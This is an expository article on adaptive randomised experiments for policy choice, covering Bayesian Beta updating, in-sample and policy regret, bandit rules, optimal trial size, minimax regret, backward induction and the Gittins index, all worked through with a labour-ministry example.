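# Adaptive treatment assignment in randomised experiments: exploration, exploitation and when to stop

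## The three decisions in an adaptive experiment

An adaptive experiment is a randomised experiment in which results from earlier participants affect which treatment later participants receive, how long the experiment lasts, or both. Medical researchers use these designs to compare drugs, and web companies use them to choose advertisements. More recently, economists have started using them to help governments and charities choose among several versions of a programme.

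Suppose a labour ministry has three programmes for jobseekers: a small cash grant, advice on interviews and employment rights, and a planning calendar with text-message reminders. The ministry wants as many people as possible to be in paid work six weeks after they enrol, so each person's outcome is yes or no. About 10,000 people will come through its offices over the next few years, and nobody knows which programme works best. In a similar real experiment, described in *An Adaptive Targeted Field Experiment*, Quinn, Caria and colleagues (2020) tested three programmes of this kind, plus a control group, on 3,770 Syrian refugees and Jordanians. An interviewer phoned each participant after six weeks to ask about wage work, and the researchers used the answers to adjust later participants' chances of being assigned to each programme.

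The ministry must decide which programme each new arrival gets, when it has learned enough to stop, and which single programme to roll out to everyone still to come. Theorists do not always leave all three decisions open. Kasy and Sautmann (2021), in *Adaptive Treatment Assignment in Experiments for Policy Choice*, fix the length of the experiment beforehand and look for the best way to assign people within it. By contrast, Qin and Russo (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments*, let the experimenter stop after any participant and give a single treatment to the rest of the population.

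Choosing what to roll out is usually easy. If the programmes cost the same, the ministry picks the one with the highest expected success rate given all the data so far. Collecting the right data and knowing when to stop are harder. For instance, *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) surveys one design that simply recommends the treatment with the higher average outcome but uses a more sophisticated rule to assign participants to treatments.

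### The fixed trial

A conventional trial settles the assignment shares and the sample size before the first person enrols. The experimenter fixes the number of participants, splits them equally and analyses the results once, at the end. The number comes from a power calculation. The experimenter names the smallest difference worth detecting, the chance of detecting it if it exists (the power) and the rate of false positives that is tolerable. With 90% power and a two-sided false-positive rate of 5%, a comparison of two groups needs roughly

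n per group = (1.96 + 1.28)² × (variance in group 1 + variance in group 2) ÷ (difference)²

where 1.96 and 1.28 are the points of the normal distribution that go with 5% and 90%. Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson (2026), in *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials*, give the example of a blood-pressure drug. To detect a difference of 5 mmHg when outcomes have a standard deviation of 15 mmHg, the trial needs about 190 patients per group.

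For a yes/no outcome with success rate θ, the variance is θ(1 − θ). To distinguish a 40% success rate from a 30% one, the ministry would need, by the formula, 10.5 × (0.24 + 0.21) ÷ 0.01, or 473 people per programme and 1,419 in all. Distinguishing 35% from 30% would take 1,839 per programme, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the required sample.

This answers one question well, but the ministry may have a different one. Kasy and Sautmann point out that the usual trial aims to establish whether a programme has a significant effect, whereas a government or charity often wants to know which of several programmes has the largest effect. These aims call for different data. If two programmes differ by half a percentage point, the ministry loses very little by picking the wrong one, so it has no reason to enrol tens of thousands of people to tell them apart. If one programme is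 plainly failing after 300 results, the ministry has no reason to keep assigning a third of newcomers to it, as a fixed trial without interim checks would.

Statisticians built the fixed design to limit the chance of approving a drug that does not work, and it does this well. An experimenter who stops early can lose some of that protection. In simulations by Sokolova and colleagues, the optimal Bayesian design for a two-treatment trial needed only 14 to 26 people per treatment on average, compared with 42 to 100 under the alternatives, but its power was substantially lower.

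### Potential outcomes, random assignment and waves

Saying that one programme is better than another means comparing what would happen to the same people under each. Statisticians call these possible results potential outcomes. Each jobseeker has three, which record whether she would be in work at six weeks with the grant, with the advice and with the reminders. Hers might be (0, 1, 0), meaning that she would be in work only with the advice. The ministry gives her one programme, so it only ever sees one of the three outcomes. The model goes back to Jerzy Neyman in 1923 and Donald Rubin in 1974. *Adaptive Experimental Design for Policy Learning* (2024) notes that researchers on bandit problems, discussed below, call the same set-up bandit feedback.

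Since no individual comparison is possible, the ministry compares averages. Each programme has its own θ, the share of the whole population who would find work under it, and the best programme has the largest θ. The success rate among people who received a programme is a fair estimate of its θ only if those people resemble the rest of the population. If caseworkers sent their keenest clients to the advice sessions, the success rate for advice would partly measure keenness. Random assignment removes this problem because it doesn't depend on who is keen. Matthews (2026) traces the standing of the randomised trial in medicine to the UK Medical Research Council's 1948 test of streptomycin against tuberculosis, for which the statistician Austin Bradford Hill designed the random allocation.

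An adaptive experiment still assigns people by lottery but changes the odds as results come in. It usually does so in waves, which are groups of people whom the ministry assigns together before it knows any of their outcomes. In Kasy and Sautmann's model, each wave is a fresh random sample of the population, and each person takes part once. At the end of a wave, the ministry records the outcomes, revises its view of the programmes and sets the share of people to assign to each programme in the next wave. An experiment with a single large wave is a fixed trial, while waves of one person let the ministry change the odds after every result.

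The model also assumes that the success rates stay constant during the experiment and that one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome. A labour ministry should consider whether both assumptions hold. The second could fail if participants apply for the same few vacancies. If both hold, the ministry can ignore the order in which results arrived, because the number of people treated and the number who found work in each programme contain all the information in the data about the success rates.

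### Updating with the Beta distribution

The ministry needs to turn those counts into beliefs about each unknown θ. The Bayesian method starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over θ before any results arrive, and combines it with the data to give the posterior. For yes/no outcomes, the Beta distribution is the convenient prior. Its density at θ is proportional to θ^(α−1) × (1−θ)^(β−1), and its mean is α/(α+β). With α = β = 1 the density is flat, so Beta(1,1) treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

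A Beta prior is easy to update. The probability of seeing s successes and f failures, in a given order, is θ^s × (1−θ)^f. Bayes' rule multiplies this by the prior density, and the product has the same form with larger exponents. A Beta(1,1) prior therefore becomes a Beta(1+s, 1+f) posterior, with mean (1+s)/(2+s+f), so the ministry only has to count successes and failures.

Say the first wave has 60 people, 20 in each programme.

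| Programme | In work after six weeks | Posterior | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash grant | 6 of 20 | Beta(7, 15) | 0.318 | 0.097 |
| Advice | 9 of 20 | Beta(10, 12) | 0.455 | 0.104 |
| Reminders | 4 of 20 | Beta(5, 17) | 0.227 | 0.087 |

Advice leads, but on these posteriors there is still roughly a one-in-six chance that the cash grant has a higher success rate than advice. Suppose the second wave assigns 30 more people to advice and 12 of them find work. The posterior for advice moves from Beta(10, 12) to Beta(22, 30). Its mean falls to 0.423, and its standard deviation falls from 0.104 to 0.068. The ministry would have reached the same posterior if all 50 people assigned to advice had arrived at once.

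Kasy and Sautmann use the flat prior as their default. Sokolova and colleagues object, with some reason, to using it for treatment effects. A flat prior makes a 95% success rate as likely as a 50% one, and two independent flat priors imply that the difference between two treatments has a standard deviation of about 0.41, far larger than most real treatment effects. A ministry that knows from past schemes that about 30% of such jobseekers find work could start from Beta(6, 14), which has a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.10. Nine successes in 20 would then give Beta(15, 25), with a mean of 0.375 instead of the 0.455 that a flat prior gives. The choice of prior matters a good deal after one small wave, but after several hundred results the two posteriors would be almost the same.

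### Exploration, exploitation and regret

After the first wave, the ministry could send everyone to advice, the treatment that looks best so far, which would be exploitation. Or it could keep trying the other treatments to learn more about them, which is exploration. Pure exploitation can keep choosing an inferior treatment. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) shows this with three treatments whose true success rates are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Suppose the worst is tried first and succeeds twice. Its posterior mean is now 0.75, while the untried treatments are still at 0.5. A rule that always picks the highest mean picks the worst treatment again, and as results accumulate, its mean settles near 0.7. Since that is still above 0.5, the rule may never try the other two.

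Exploration also has to be selective. Russo and colleagues describe three treatments. The first has had about 600 successes in 1,000 trials and the second about 400 in 1,000. The third has had only a handful of trials and has the same expected success rate as the second, 0.4. More trials of the second would be a waste because it has almost no chance of being the best, but the third might turn out to have a success rate above 0.6.

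Regret usually measures how much a rule loses compared with always giving the best treatment. Suppose the true success rates, which the ministry doesn't know, are 30% for the grant, 40% for advice and 25% for reminders. In the first wave, the 20 people on the grant are each 10 percentage points less likely to find a job than they would be with advice, and the 20 on reminders are each 15 points less likely. The expected loss is 2 + 3 = 5 jobs. This is in-sample regret, the loss to participants in the experiment. Policy regret is the loss per person after the roll-out, which is zero if the ministry rolls out advice, 0.10 if it rolls out the grant and 0.15 if it rolls out reminders.

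Planners cannot know before the experiment ends which programme the ministry will choose, so they look at expected policy regret, which weights the loss from each wrong choice by its probability. If the data would lead the ministry to choose the grant 10% of the time and reminders 1% of the time, expected policy regret is 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.15 = 0.0115, or about 115 jobs over nearly 10,000 people. Another wave of 60, split equally among the programmes, would lose five more jobs among participants. Ignoring fieldwork costs, the wave is worth running if it cuts expected policy regret by more than about 0.0005 per person. The ministry must decide for itself how to weigh participants against the people who come later, and its decision changes the design.

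The multi-armed bandit problem takes its name from "one-armed bandit", an old slang term for a slot machine. A gambler faces a machine with several arms, each with its own unknown payoff distribution, and repeatedly chooses which to pull to maximise the total payoff. For the ministry, the arms are the programmes and a payoff is a person in work. The gambler cares only about in-sample regret, because every pull counts towards the total and there is no later population to consider.

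Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, considered two coins of unknown bias and a dollar for every head. Someone who picks a coin at random and sticks to it can lose as much as 50 cents a toss, on average, compared with always tossing the better coin. A simple rule, keeping the same coin after a head and switching after a tail, limits this loss to 17.2 cents a toss in the long run. The rule is still crude, because it keeps switching when both options fail more often than they succeed. With two programmes whose success rates are 40% and 30%, it would give the better one to only 54% of people. Robbins then found a rule whose average loss per toss shrinks to zero. The player tosses whichever coin has the better average so far, except at rare times, set in advance, when each coin gets a turn regardless.

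### Bandits and sequential tests

The ministry's problem combines two lines of research that developed largely separately. The first, on bandits, starts with William Thompson, who in 1933 proposed assigning each of two medical treatments with a probability equal to its chance of being the better one. Researchers mostly ignored the idea for decades. The second line concerns when to stop. During the Second World War, Abraham Wald developed a test that takes observations one at a time. In *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, Wald (1945) proposed adding cases until the evidence is strong enough to choose, given the risks of error the investigator will accept. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that, for deciding between two simple hypotheses, no test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer observations on average. Robbins saw that Wald had removed the need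 to fix the sample size in advance, but that an experimenter with several populations must also decide which to sample next. His own coin problem was about which coin to toss next and involved no final decision, though he did sketch a version in which each toss costs money and the player may quit. Lai and Siegmund (2018), in *Herbert Robbins*, describe how bandit theory flourished from the 1980s. A separate literature developed on identifying the best arm quickly, with little regard for what participants lose along the way. Qin and Russo observe that neither approach fits practice. Companies run a bandit algorithm for a while and then want to settle on one option, but an algorithm that keeps regret low soon stops sampling the losing arms, so it gathers evidence for a final choice slowly.

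## Choosing whose outcomes count and what experimenting costs

The labour ministry can't compare two designs until it decides what counts as a loss. It might count the jobs participants miss during the experiment, the jobs everyone else misses afterwards, the cost of fieldwork, or some mixture of these. Each choice gives a different formula for the loss, and two formulas can rank the same two designs in opposite orders.

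The shortfall of programme k, Δ(k), is the best programme's success rate minus k's own. The experiment has n participants, and participant i gets programme D(i). The ministry then rolls out programme d. The population horizon, N, is the number of people who get a programme during or after the experiment.

| Objective | What the planner tries to make small, on average |
|---|---|
| In-sample regret | Δ(D(1)) + Δ(D(2)) + … + Δ(D(n)) |
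| Policy regret | Δ(d) |
| Total regret over N people | in-sample regret + (N − n) × Δ(d) |
| Roll-out loss plus sampling cost | (N − n) × Δ(d) + c × n, where c is the cost of one observation |
| Probability of a wrong choice | 1 if d is not the best programme, 0 if it is |
| Discounted regret | Δ(D(1)) + δΔ(D(2)) + δ²Δ(D(3)) + …, with δ just below 1 |

In-sample regret is the right measure when the people in the experiment are the people the planner wants to help. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, give the example of a trial for a severe disease, where a wrong treatment greatly harms the enrolled patients. They contrast it with a company that tests several skin cream formulas before selling one. The company has little reason to care how the creams affect the testers' skin, so it should use policy regret. Kasy and Sautmann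 also use policy regret, arguing that a government can disregard participants' outcomes if they are few compared with the population.

Total regret suits a planner who draws participants from the same limited group that will later get the roll-out, such as a firm with a mailing list. It counts a job lost in the experiment the same as a job lost later. If gathering data takes money or staff time, the planner also needs c, the cost per observation, in the same units as the benefit. If following up one jobseeker uses money that could otherwise have found work for a fiftieth of a person, then c is 0.02 jobs and 1,000 interviews cost the equivalent of 20 jobs. Adusumilli (2025), in *How to Sample and When to Stop Sampling*, uses a constant cost per observation and leaves out participants' outcomes. Adusumilli measures costs and benefits per person in the roll-out, so the same fieldwork cost approaches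 zero per person as the roll-out grows. Qin and Russo combine the participants' regret with a cost for the length of the experiment.

Discounting helps when N is unknown. The discount factor δ might be the probability that the scheme continues long enough to treat one more person. With δ = 0.9999, everyone who might ever arrive has a combined weight of 1/(1 − δ), or 10,000, and those who come after the first 1,000 participants account for about 9,050 of it.

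### Weighing a mistake by its size

Unlike expected policy regret, the probability of a wrong choice does not reflect how much worse the chosen programme is than the best one. Suppose one design has a 30% chance of picking a programme that is 1 percentage point worse than the best, and another has a 5% chance of picking one that is 15 percentage points worse. The second design picks the best programme more often, but its expected policy regret is 0.0075, against 0.003 for the first.

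In realistic cases too, an experiment can often miss the best treatment and still have low regret. In simulations that Kasy and Sautmann calibrated to published experiments in development economics, equal assignment identified the best treatment 93% of the time in one case and only 53% of the time in another, where the best treatments were similarly effective. Average policy regret was 0.5 points in the first case and 0.9 in the second. A planner who insisted on being right 95% of the time would have to run the second experiment for much longer to gain less than one point. Adusumilli makes the same objection to rules that fix the probability of a correct choice in advance. Adusumilli's own minimax-regret rule picks the worse of two treatments about 23% of the time in the situation hardest for it.

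Conventional significance tests also account only for the probability of errors, not their consequences. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, points out that medical researchers usually accept a 5% chance of adopting a useless innovation and a 10–20% chance of missing a good one, and that testing theory doesn't justify the imbalance. The tolerated error rate also doesn't fall when more welfare is at stake. Feit and Berman (2018), in *Test & Roll*, point out that if two web pages perform equally well and switching is free, a firm loses nothing by wrongly declaring one the winner.

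They compare two test sizes for a website with 100,000 expected visitors, using a prior estimated from 2,101 earlier website tests. A conventional test to detect a 2% improvement needs 18,468 visitors per page and leads to choosing the worse page 3.6% of the time. The test that maximises total clicks needs 2,284 visitors per page and leads to choosing the worse page 10% of the time, yet it yields 476 more clicks overall. This is because the larger test shows the worse page to thousands of extra visitors, and the mistakes it prevents are mostly small.

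A probability objective still suits someone who wants a correct ranking, such as a researcher who wants to publish one. It is less useful to a ministry that will be judged on employment.

### One trial, three population sizes

Suppose two programmes have success rates of 0.50 and 0.52, and the ministry assigns 500 people to each. The 500 people on the worse programme have, on average, 500 × 0.02 = 10 fewer successes than they would have had on the better one. The difference between the two observed rates has a standard deviation of √(0.25/500 + 0.2496/500), or about 0.032. The true gap is 0.63 standard deviations, so the worse programme has the higher observed rate about 26% of the time.

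If N is 2,000, the roll-out covers 1,000 people, and the expected loss is 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.26, or about 5 successes. If N is a million, the same calculation gives about 5,300. Kawato and Sakaguchi (2026), in *How Much to Experiment?*, write the total for an evenly split trial of m people as

total regret = gap × [m/2 + (N − m) × probability of picking the worse treatment].

Their formula also gives the best trial size for a planner who knew that the gap was two points but not which programme was ahead.

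| N | Loss in a trial of 1,000 | Expected roll-out loss | Total | Best trial size | Total at that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10 | 5 | 15 | about 630 | 15 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 47 | 57 | about 2,600 | 49 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 5,264 | 5,274 | about 20,000 | 246 |

A trial of 1,000 people is slightly too large for the smallest population and far too small for the largest. The formula for 90% power gives about 13,100 people per programme in every row, which is more than the whole population in the first two rows.

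Kawato and Sakaguchi show that the ministry can rule out some trial sizes without knowing the gap in advance. If it splits the trial evenly between two treatments and then gives everyone else the one that did better, a trial of more than N/3 people always has higher total regret than a trial of exactly N/3. The limit comes from the hardest case, where the gap is tiny compared with the noise. There, a trial of m people improves on a coin toss by an amount proportional to √m, and the other N − m people benefit, so the total benefit is proportional to (N − m)√m, which peaks at m = N/3. When the gap is larger, the best trial size is smaller. The result uses a normal approximation. With three or more treatments whose outcomes have equal variances, the limit is higher than N/3 and depends on the number of treatments. If their variances differ even slightly, this kind of comparison cannot rule out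 any trial size.

The result was checked with earnings data from a US job-training experiment. For a population of 20,000, a trial on half the people led to the worse option 14.5% of the time, compared with 18.7% for a trial on a third. But the larger trial still had higher total regret, at 31.9% of what the population would lose if everyone got the worse option, compared with 28.2% for the smaller trial.

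### Bayes, minimax and minimax regret

All these losses depend on success rates the ministry does not know, so it also needs a way to combine results across the possible rates. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, sets out three ways to do this. Let W(rule, θ) be the expected welfare from a rule when the true success rates are θ, and let W*(θ) be the welfare from always using the best treatment.

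- Bayes: choose the rule with the largest average of W(rule, θ), weighting each θ by a prior.
- Maximin, or plain minimax: choose the rule with the largest value of W(rule, θ) at its worst θ.
- Minimax regret: choose the rule with the smallest value of W*(θ) − W(rule, θ) at its worst θ.

The choice between Bayes and minimax regret is separate from the choice of objective, since a planner can apply either to policy regret, total regret or welfare net of sampling costs. For a Bayesian, maximising average welfare and minimising average regret select the same rule, because W*(θ) does not depend on the rule. Maximising worst-case welfare and minimising worst-case regret can select different rules, because subtracting welfare from W*(θ) can change which θ is the worst case.

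Suppose the ministry's existing scheme has a known success rate of 30%, and a new one could have any rate from 20% to 50%. If the ministry never adopts the new scheme, its welfare is 30% in every case. If it adopts the new scheme after good trial results, those results could occur by luck when the true rate is 20%, so its expected welfare in that case is below 30%. Under maximin, the ministry should therefore keep the old scheme whatever the data show, so it has no reason to pay for a trial. *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023) gives the general argument, and *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) extends the result to cases where even unlimited data would not show which treatment is better. The statistician Leonard Savage complained of this problem in 1951. Notes from cemmap, a British research centre for econometrics,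 quote his remark that under minimax "no amount of relevant experimentation" might move a planner to stop acting as if in complete ignorance.

Minimax regret avoids this because it also counts missed opportunities. Never adopting the new scheme risks a regret of 20 points if its true rate is 50%. Testing it on 100 people and adopting it if more than 30 find work has a worst-case expected policy regret of less than one point. If the new scheme is much better or much worse, the trial will almost certainly reveal it, and if it is only slightly different, choosing the wrong scheme has little effect on how many people find work.

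According to the cemmap notes, Herman Chernoff objected to the criterion in 1954 because adding an option nobody would pick can change the choice between the others. Suppose the grant finds work for 50% of people in a strong labour market and 20% in a weak one, while advice finds work for 20% and 40%. The grant's largest regret is 20 points and advice's is 30, so the ministry chooses the grant. If the ministry could also offer subsidised jobs that would help nobody in a strong market and 70% in a weak one, the largest regrets would become 50 for the grant, 30 for advice and 50 for subsidised jobs, and the ministry would switch to advice.

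Minimax regret also does not always determine how large a trial should be. Kawato and Sakaguchi show that if the gap between treatments could be arbitrarily large, worst-case total regret is infinite for every trial size, because half the participants get the worse treatment. If the planner limits the gap but not the noise, every trial size has the same worst-case regret. Yes/no outcomes limit both, but the answer still depends heavily on the largest gap the planner considers plausible. For two programmes and 10,000 people, their formula gives a minimax-regret trial of roughly 230 people if any gap is possible, and roughly 1,200 if the ministry rules out gaps above 10 points.

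A Bayesian needs a prior instead. Feit and Berman derive the best size for each of two groups when outcomes have standard deviation s and the two treatment means come independently from a normal prior with standard deviation σ:

n per group = √[(N/4)(s/σ)² + ((3/4)(s/σ)²)²] − (3/4)(s/σ)².

The ministry's informed prior has a mean success rate of 30% and a standard deviation of 10 points, so (s/σ)² = 0.21/0.01 = 21. The formula then gives about 214 people per programme when N = 10,000 and about 2,276 when N = 1,000,000. The best trial size grows roughly with the square root of N, so a population 100 times larger needs a trial only about 11 times larger. Both trials are smaller than the best sizes for a two-point gap because the expected gap under this prior is about 11 points.

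Adusumilli notes that a minimax-regret rule is the Bayes rule for the prior that maximises the planner's expected regret. A ministry with records from many similar schemes has good grounds for a less pessimistic prior and should use it. Without such records, minimax regret is the more defensible choice, and Adusumilli derives a stopping rule from it.

### Why low in-sample regret slows the final choice

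Thompson sampling and other good bandit rules keep in-sample regret very low by giving losing treatments to only about log n of the first n people. Bubeck and colleagues proved that this has a price. If a rule's expected in-sample regret never exceeds a constant times some function ε(n), whatever the success rates, then for any three or more distinct success rates below 1 there is a way of assigning them to the treatments for which

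expected policy regret ≥ (Δ/2) × e^(−D × ε(n)),

where Δ is the gap between the best and second-best treatments and D is a constant that depends on the success rates. The phrase about assigning the rates is there because a rule that always recommends treatment 1 will sometimes be right by luck. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), a survey, condenses the result to one line: policy regret is at least e^(−C × in-sample regret), for some constant C.

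For the best bandit rules, ε(n) is log n, so the bound is a power of n, such as 1/n or 1/n². An equal split does much better as n grows, because its policy regret falls exponentially.

The proof uses a run of bad luck in which the best treatment fails for everyone who gets it. A rule with low in-sample regret soon stops using a treatment that looks so poor, so the run only has to last for a few people. Suppose the best treatment succeeds 40% of the time and the rule gives a poor-looking treatment to about 2 log n of n people. The chance that it fails for all of them is 0.6^(2 log n), or roughly 1/n, which is about one in a thousand with 1,000 participants. If those participants were split equally among three treatments, the best treatment would have to fail for all 333 people who got it, and the chance of that is about 1 in 10⁷⁴. In the proof the worst treatment also has no successes, so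 the data cannot distinguish the best from the worst and any recommendation must sometimes be wrong.

Bubeck and colleagues warn that the theorem is informative only for large n. In their simulations with 20 treatments, a bandit rule led to better final choices than an equal split at moderate sample sizes, because it quickly concentrated on the most promising treatments. In Kasy and Sautmann's simulated experiment with about 1,000 participants in ten waves, Thompson sampling cut average in-sample regret from 17.8 points under an equal split to 4.2, and policy regret from 0.51 to 0.13. A ministry running a trial of that size need not assume that improving participants' outcomes will worsen its final decision.

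### Showing that something works

Before choosing a programme, a planner may only want to know whether any candidate deserves a larger trial. *Demonstration Experiments* (Imbens, Masoero and colleagues, 2026) treats this as an objective in its own right. Each treatment g has an unknown mean μ(g) and a benchmark u(g) that the planner already knows, such as the success rate of the existing scheme. The null hypothesis is that no treatment beats its benchmark, and the alternative is that at least one does. The planner doesn't have to find out which treatment is best or measure its effect precisely.

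Testing whether any treatment beats its benchmark is easier than testing which treatment is best, which requires enough data on every treatment to compare them all. One test takes each participant's outcome, subtracts the benchmark for their treatment, divides by that treatment's standard deviation and adds up the results. If no treatment beats its benchmark, this sum cannot be positive on average, however the experimenter moves people between treatments. The experimenter can therefore assign more people to whichever treatment looks promising. The test is most powerful when most participants get the treatment with the highest ratio of gain to standard deviation, so a small, steady gain can be more useful for the test than a larger but erratic one.

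The ministry's three programmes have true rates of 30%, 40% and 25%, and the benchmark is 30%. If 300 participants are split equally, the poor results for reminders offset much of the gain from advice, and the scaled sum averages only 0.5, well below the 1.64 needed for significance at the 5% level. If all 300 receive advice, it averages 3.5. An adaptive design can get much closer to 3.5 than an equal split does, but cannot reach it, because some participants must be assigned to the other programmes to find out that advice is the promising one.

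## Computing the optimal plan by working backwards

Once the ministry has an objective and a prior, it can calculate the best design. Dynamic programming does this by starting at the end of the experiment, where the best choice is obvious, and working back to the first participant. Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, traces its use on bandit problems to a 1956 paper by Richard Bellman, the mathematician who developed the technique. Bellman's version had one treatment with a known success rate and one with an unknown rate, and a small case can be worked out in a few lines.

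### Two people left

Suppose the ministry's existing scheme finds work for exactly half its clients. A new scheme has an unknown success rate with a flat Beta(1,1) prior, so its expected rate is also one half. Two people are left to treat, and the ministry wants as many of them as possible to find work.

The calculation begins with the second person, who should get whichever scheme has the higher expected rate by then. If the first person tried the new scheme and found work, the posterior is Beta(2,1), with mean 2/3, and the second person should get the new scheme too. If the first person did not find work, the posterior is Beta(1,2), with mean 1/3, and the second person should get the existing scheme. Trying the new scheme first therefore gives

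1/2 + (1/2 × 2/3) + (1/2 × 1/2) = 13/12 expected successes.

Starting with the existing scheme gives 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, because the ministry learns nothing from it. The first person's chances are the same either way, so the extra 1/12 comes entirely from what the ministry learns.

Suppose that M people come after a single trial and all get the same scheme. Each has a 7/12 chance of finding work instead of 1/2, so the trial adds M/12 successes on average. It is worth running if it costs less than those extra successes are worth. The flat prior makes this gain large. If the existing scheme's rate were 30% and the prior for the new one were the informed Beta(6,14), one trial would add only M/100 successes.

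### The Bellman equation

For longer experiments, the ministry needs a systematic way to do the same thing. The state, x, records the successes and failures under each treatment so far and how many more observations the ministry can make. At each state the ministry can assign the next person to some treatment k or stop and roll one out. Let p(k) be the posterior mean success rate of treatment k, c the cost of an observation and V(x) the expected number of successes in the roll-out, minus future sampling costs, if every later decision is the best one. Then V(x) is the larger of

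- stopping: M × the highest p(k)
- continuing: the highest value, over treatments k, of −c + p(k) × V(x after a success on k) + (1 − p(k)) × V(x after a failure on k).

This is the Bellman equation. When no observations remain, only the first line applies, which gives V for every final state. The ministry then uses the second line to find V one observation earlier, and repeats this step back to the start, a procedure called backward induction. For a planner who also counts participants' outcomes, the second line gains the term p(k). For a pure bandit player, the equation has no stopping line and no sampling cost.

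This example uses the two schemes above. It allows at most three trials, each counted as a loss of one success, with 100 people to treat afterwards. Only trials of the new scheme are informative.

| New scheme's results so far | Stop now | Run another trial | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 successes | 75.0 | 74.0 | Roll out the new scheme |
| 1 success, 1 failure | 50.0 | 54.0 | Continue |
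| 2 failures | 50.0 | 49.0 | Keep the existing scheme |
| 1 success | 66.7 | 67.0 | Continue |
| 1 failure | 50.0 | 50.3 | Continue |
| None | 50.0 | 57.7 | Continue |

After one success and one failure, the new scheme's expected rate is 1/2. Success in a third trial would raise it to 3/5. Failure would lower it to 2/5, and the ministry would keep the existing scheme, which is worth 50. The two results are equally likely, so the average value is (60 + 50)/2 = 55, or 54 after subtracting the trial's cost of 1. Using 54 in the row for one success gives 2/3 × 75 + 1/3 × 54 − 1 = 67.

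A ministry that looked only one person ahead would stop after the first trial, because the next result could at worst bring the two schemes level, which would not change its decision. Backward induction takes into account that two more results could change it.

### Planning a whole wave

In an experiment with waves, the action is a split of the next wave among the treatments. Kasy and Sautmann (2021), in the *Supplement to "Adaptive Treatment Assignment in Experiments for Policy Choice"*, write out the equations for this case. After the last wave, the value is the highest posterior mean, less the cost of that treatment if costs differ. Before each wave, the planner takes every possible split, averages the value over every possible set of results, and picks the split with the highest average. If n people get a treatment with a Beta(α, β) posterior, the probability of s successes is

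C(n, s) × B(α + s, β + n − s) / B(α, β),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s people from n and B is the beta function.

In an example with ten people, three treatments, flat priors and two waves, the best first wave has five or six people. Suppose it has six, two on each treatment. If every treatment then has one success and one failure, the best split of the remaining four people is two, one and one. If one treatment has two successes and the others have one success each, the leader should get three of the four. The leader gets most of the people, even though the objective ignores participants' own outcomes, because results for a treatment that is far behind are unlikely to change the final choice.

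The best split can also be uneven when two treatments have performed equally well. If two treatments each succeeded with both people who received them and the third failed with both, the exact solution assigns three people to one of the leading treatments and one to the other. By the formula above, the expected success rate after the roll-out is then 81.2%, compared with 80.5% for an even split. Kasy and Sautmann compare this to a stock option, which can be worth more when the share price is more volatile. Information is also useful only when it changes a decision, so learning a lot about one treatment can be better than learning a little about both.

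### The Gittins index

Backward induction is difficult because the state covers all the treatments at once. In 1974 Gittins and Jones found a version of the bandit problem that splits into a separate, much smaller problem for each treatment. In this version, people keep arriving for ever and the player discounts each successive person's outcome by a further factor of δ.

Take one treatment and set it beside an imaginary alternative with a known success rate λ. The player can use the treatment for as long as seems worthwhile and then switch to the alternative for good. If λ is low, it's best to start with the treatment, and if λ is high, it's best to switch at once. The Gittins index is the λ at which the two are equally good. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, sum up the idea as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one. As a formula, the index is

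G = the maximum over τ of E[p₀ + δp₁ + … + δ^(τ−1)p(τ−1)] / E[1 + δ + … + δ^(τ−1)],

where pᵢ is the posterior mean after i more people have had the treatment, and τ, which is at least 1, is the number of people after which the player stops using it. The player may let τ depend on the results. The index is therefore the best discounted success rate the player can expect from a run that can end at any time. The Gittins index theorem states that giving each person the treatment with the highest index maximises expected discounted successes.

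*Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (Villar, Bowden and Wason, 2015) tabulates the index for δ = 0.99, where everyone who will ever arrive has a combined weight of 100. An untried treatment with a flat prior has an index of 0.870, although its expected success rate is only 0.5. A player with a treatment known to work 85% of the time should therefore still try the new one. If it fails the first time, its index falls to 0.701 and the player returns to the known treatment. The new treatment's index starts so high because the player can keep using it if it succeeds, which creates the chance of a long run of successes.

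The index also favours treatments with little data. A treatment with a Beta(2,3) posterior has an expected rate of 0.4 and an index of 0.673, while one with a Beta(6,6) posterior has an expected rate of 0.5 and an index of 0.650. The next person therefore gets the first treatment, despite its lower expected rate.

Solving a problem with three treatments and 100 people takes about 1.1 billion steps by dynamic programming but only 4,851 with the index, according to formulas given by Villar and colleagues. The same table of indices works for any number of treatments. *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits* (2019) comes with free software that computes the index for yes/no and normally distributed outcomes.

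### Why the index theorem does not cover most policy experiments

The theorem relies on four conditions: an endless horizon, geometric discounting (the constant factor δ), independent treatments, and only one treatment's state changing at a time. Policy experiments usually break several of them.

With a finite number of people, information loses value as fewer remain to be treated. Villar and colleagues calculate the Whittle index, a version of the index for this case that also depends on how many people remain.

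| People still to come | Untried, Beta(1,1) | Beta(2,3) | Beta(6,6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless, δ = 0.99 | 0.8699 | 0.6726 | 0.6504 |
| 80 | 0.8558 | 0.6552 | 0.6380 |
| 40 | 0.8107 | 0.6067 | 0.6075 |
| 1 | 0.5000 | 0.4000 | 0.5000 |

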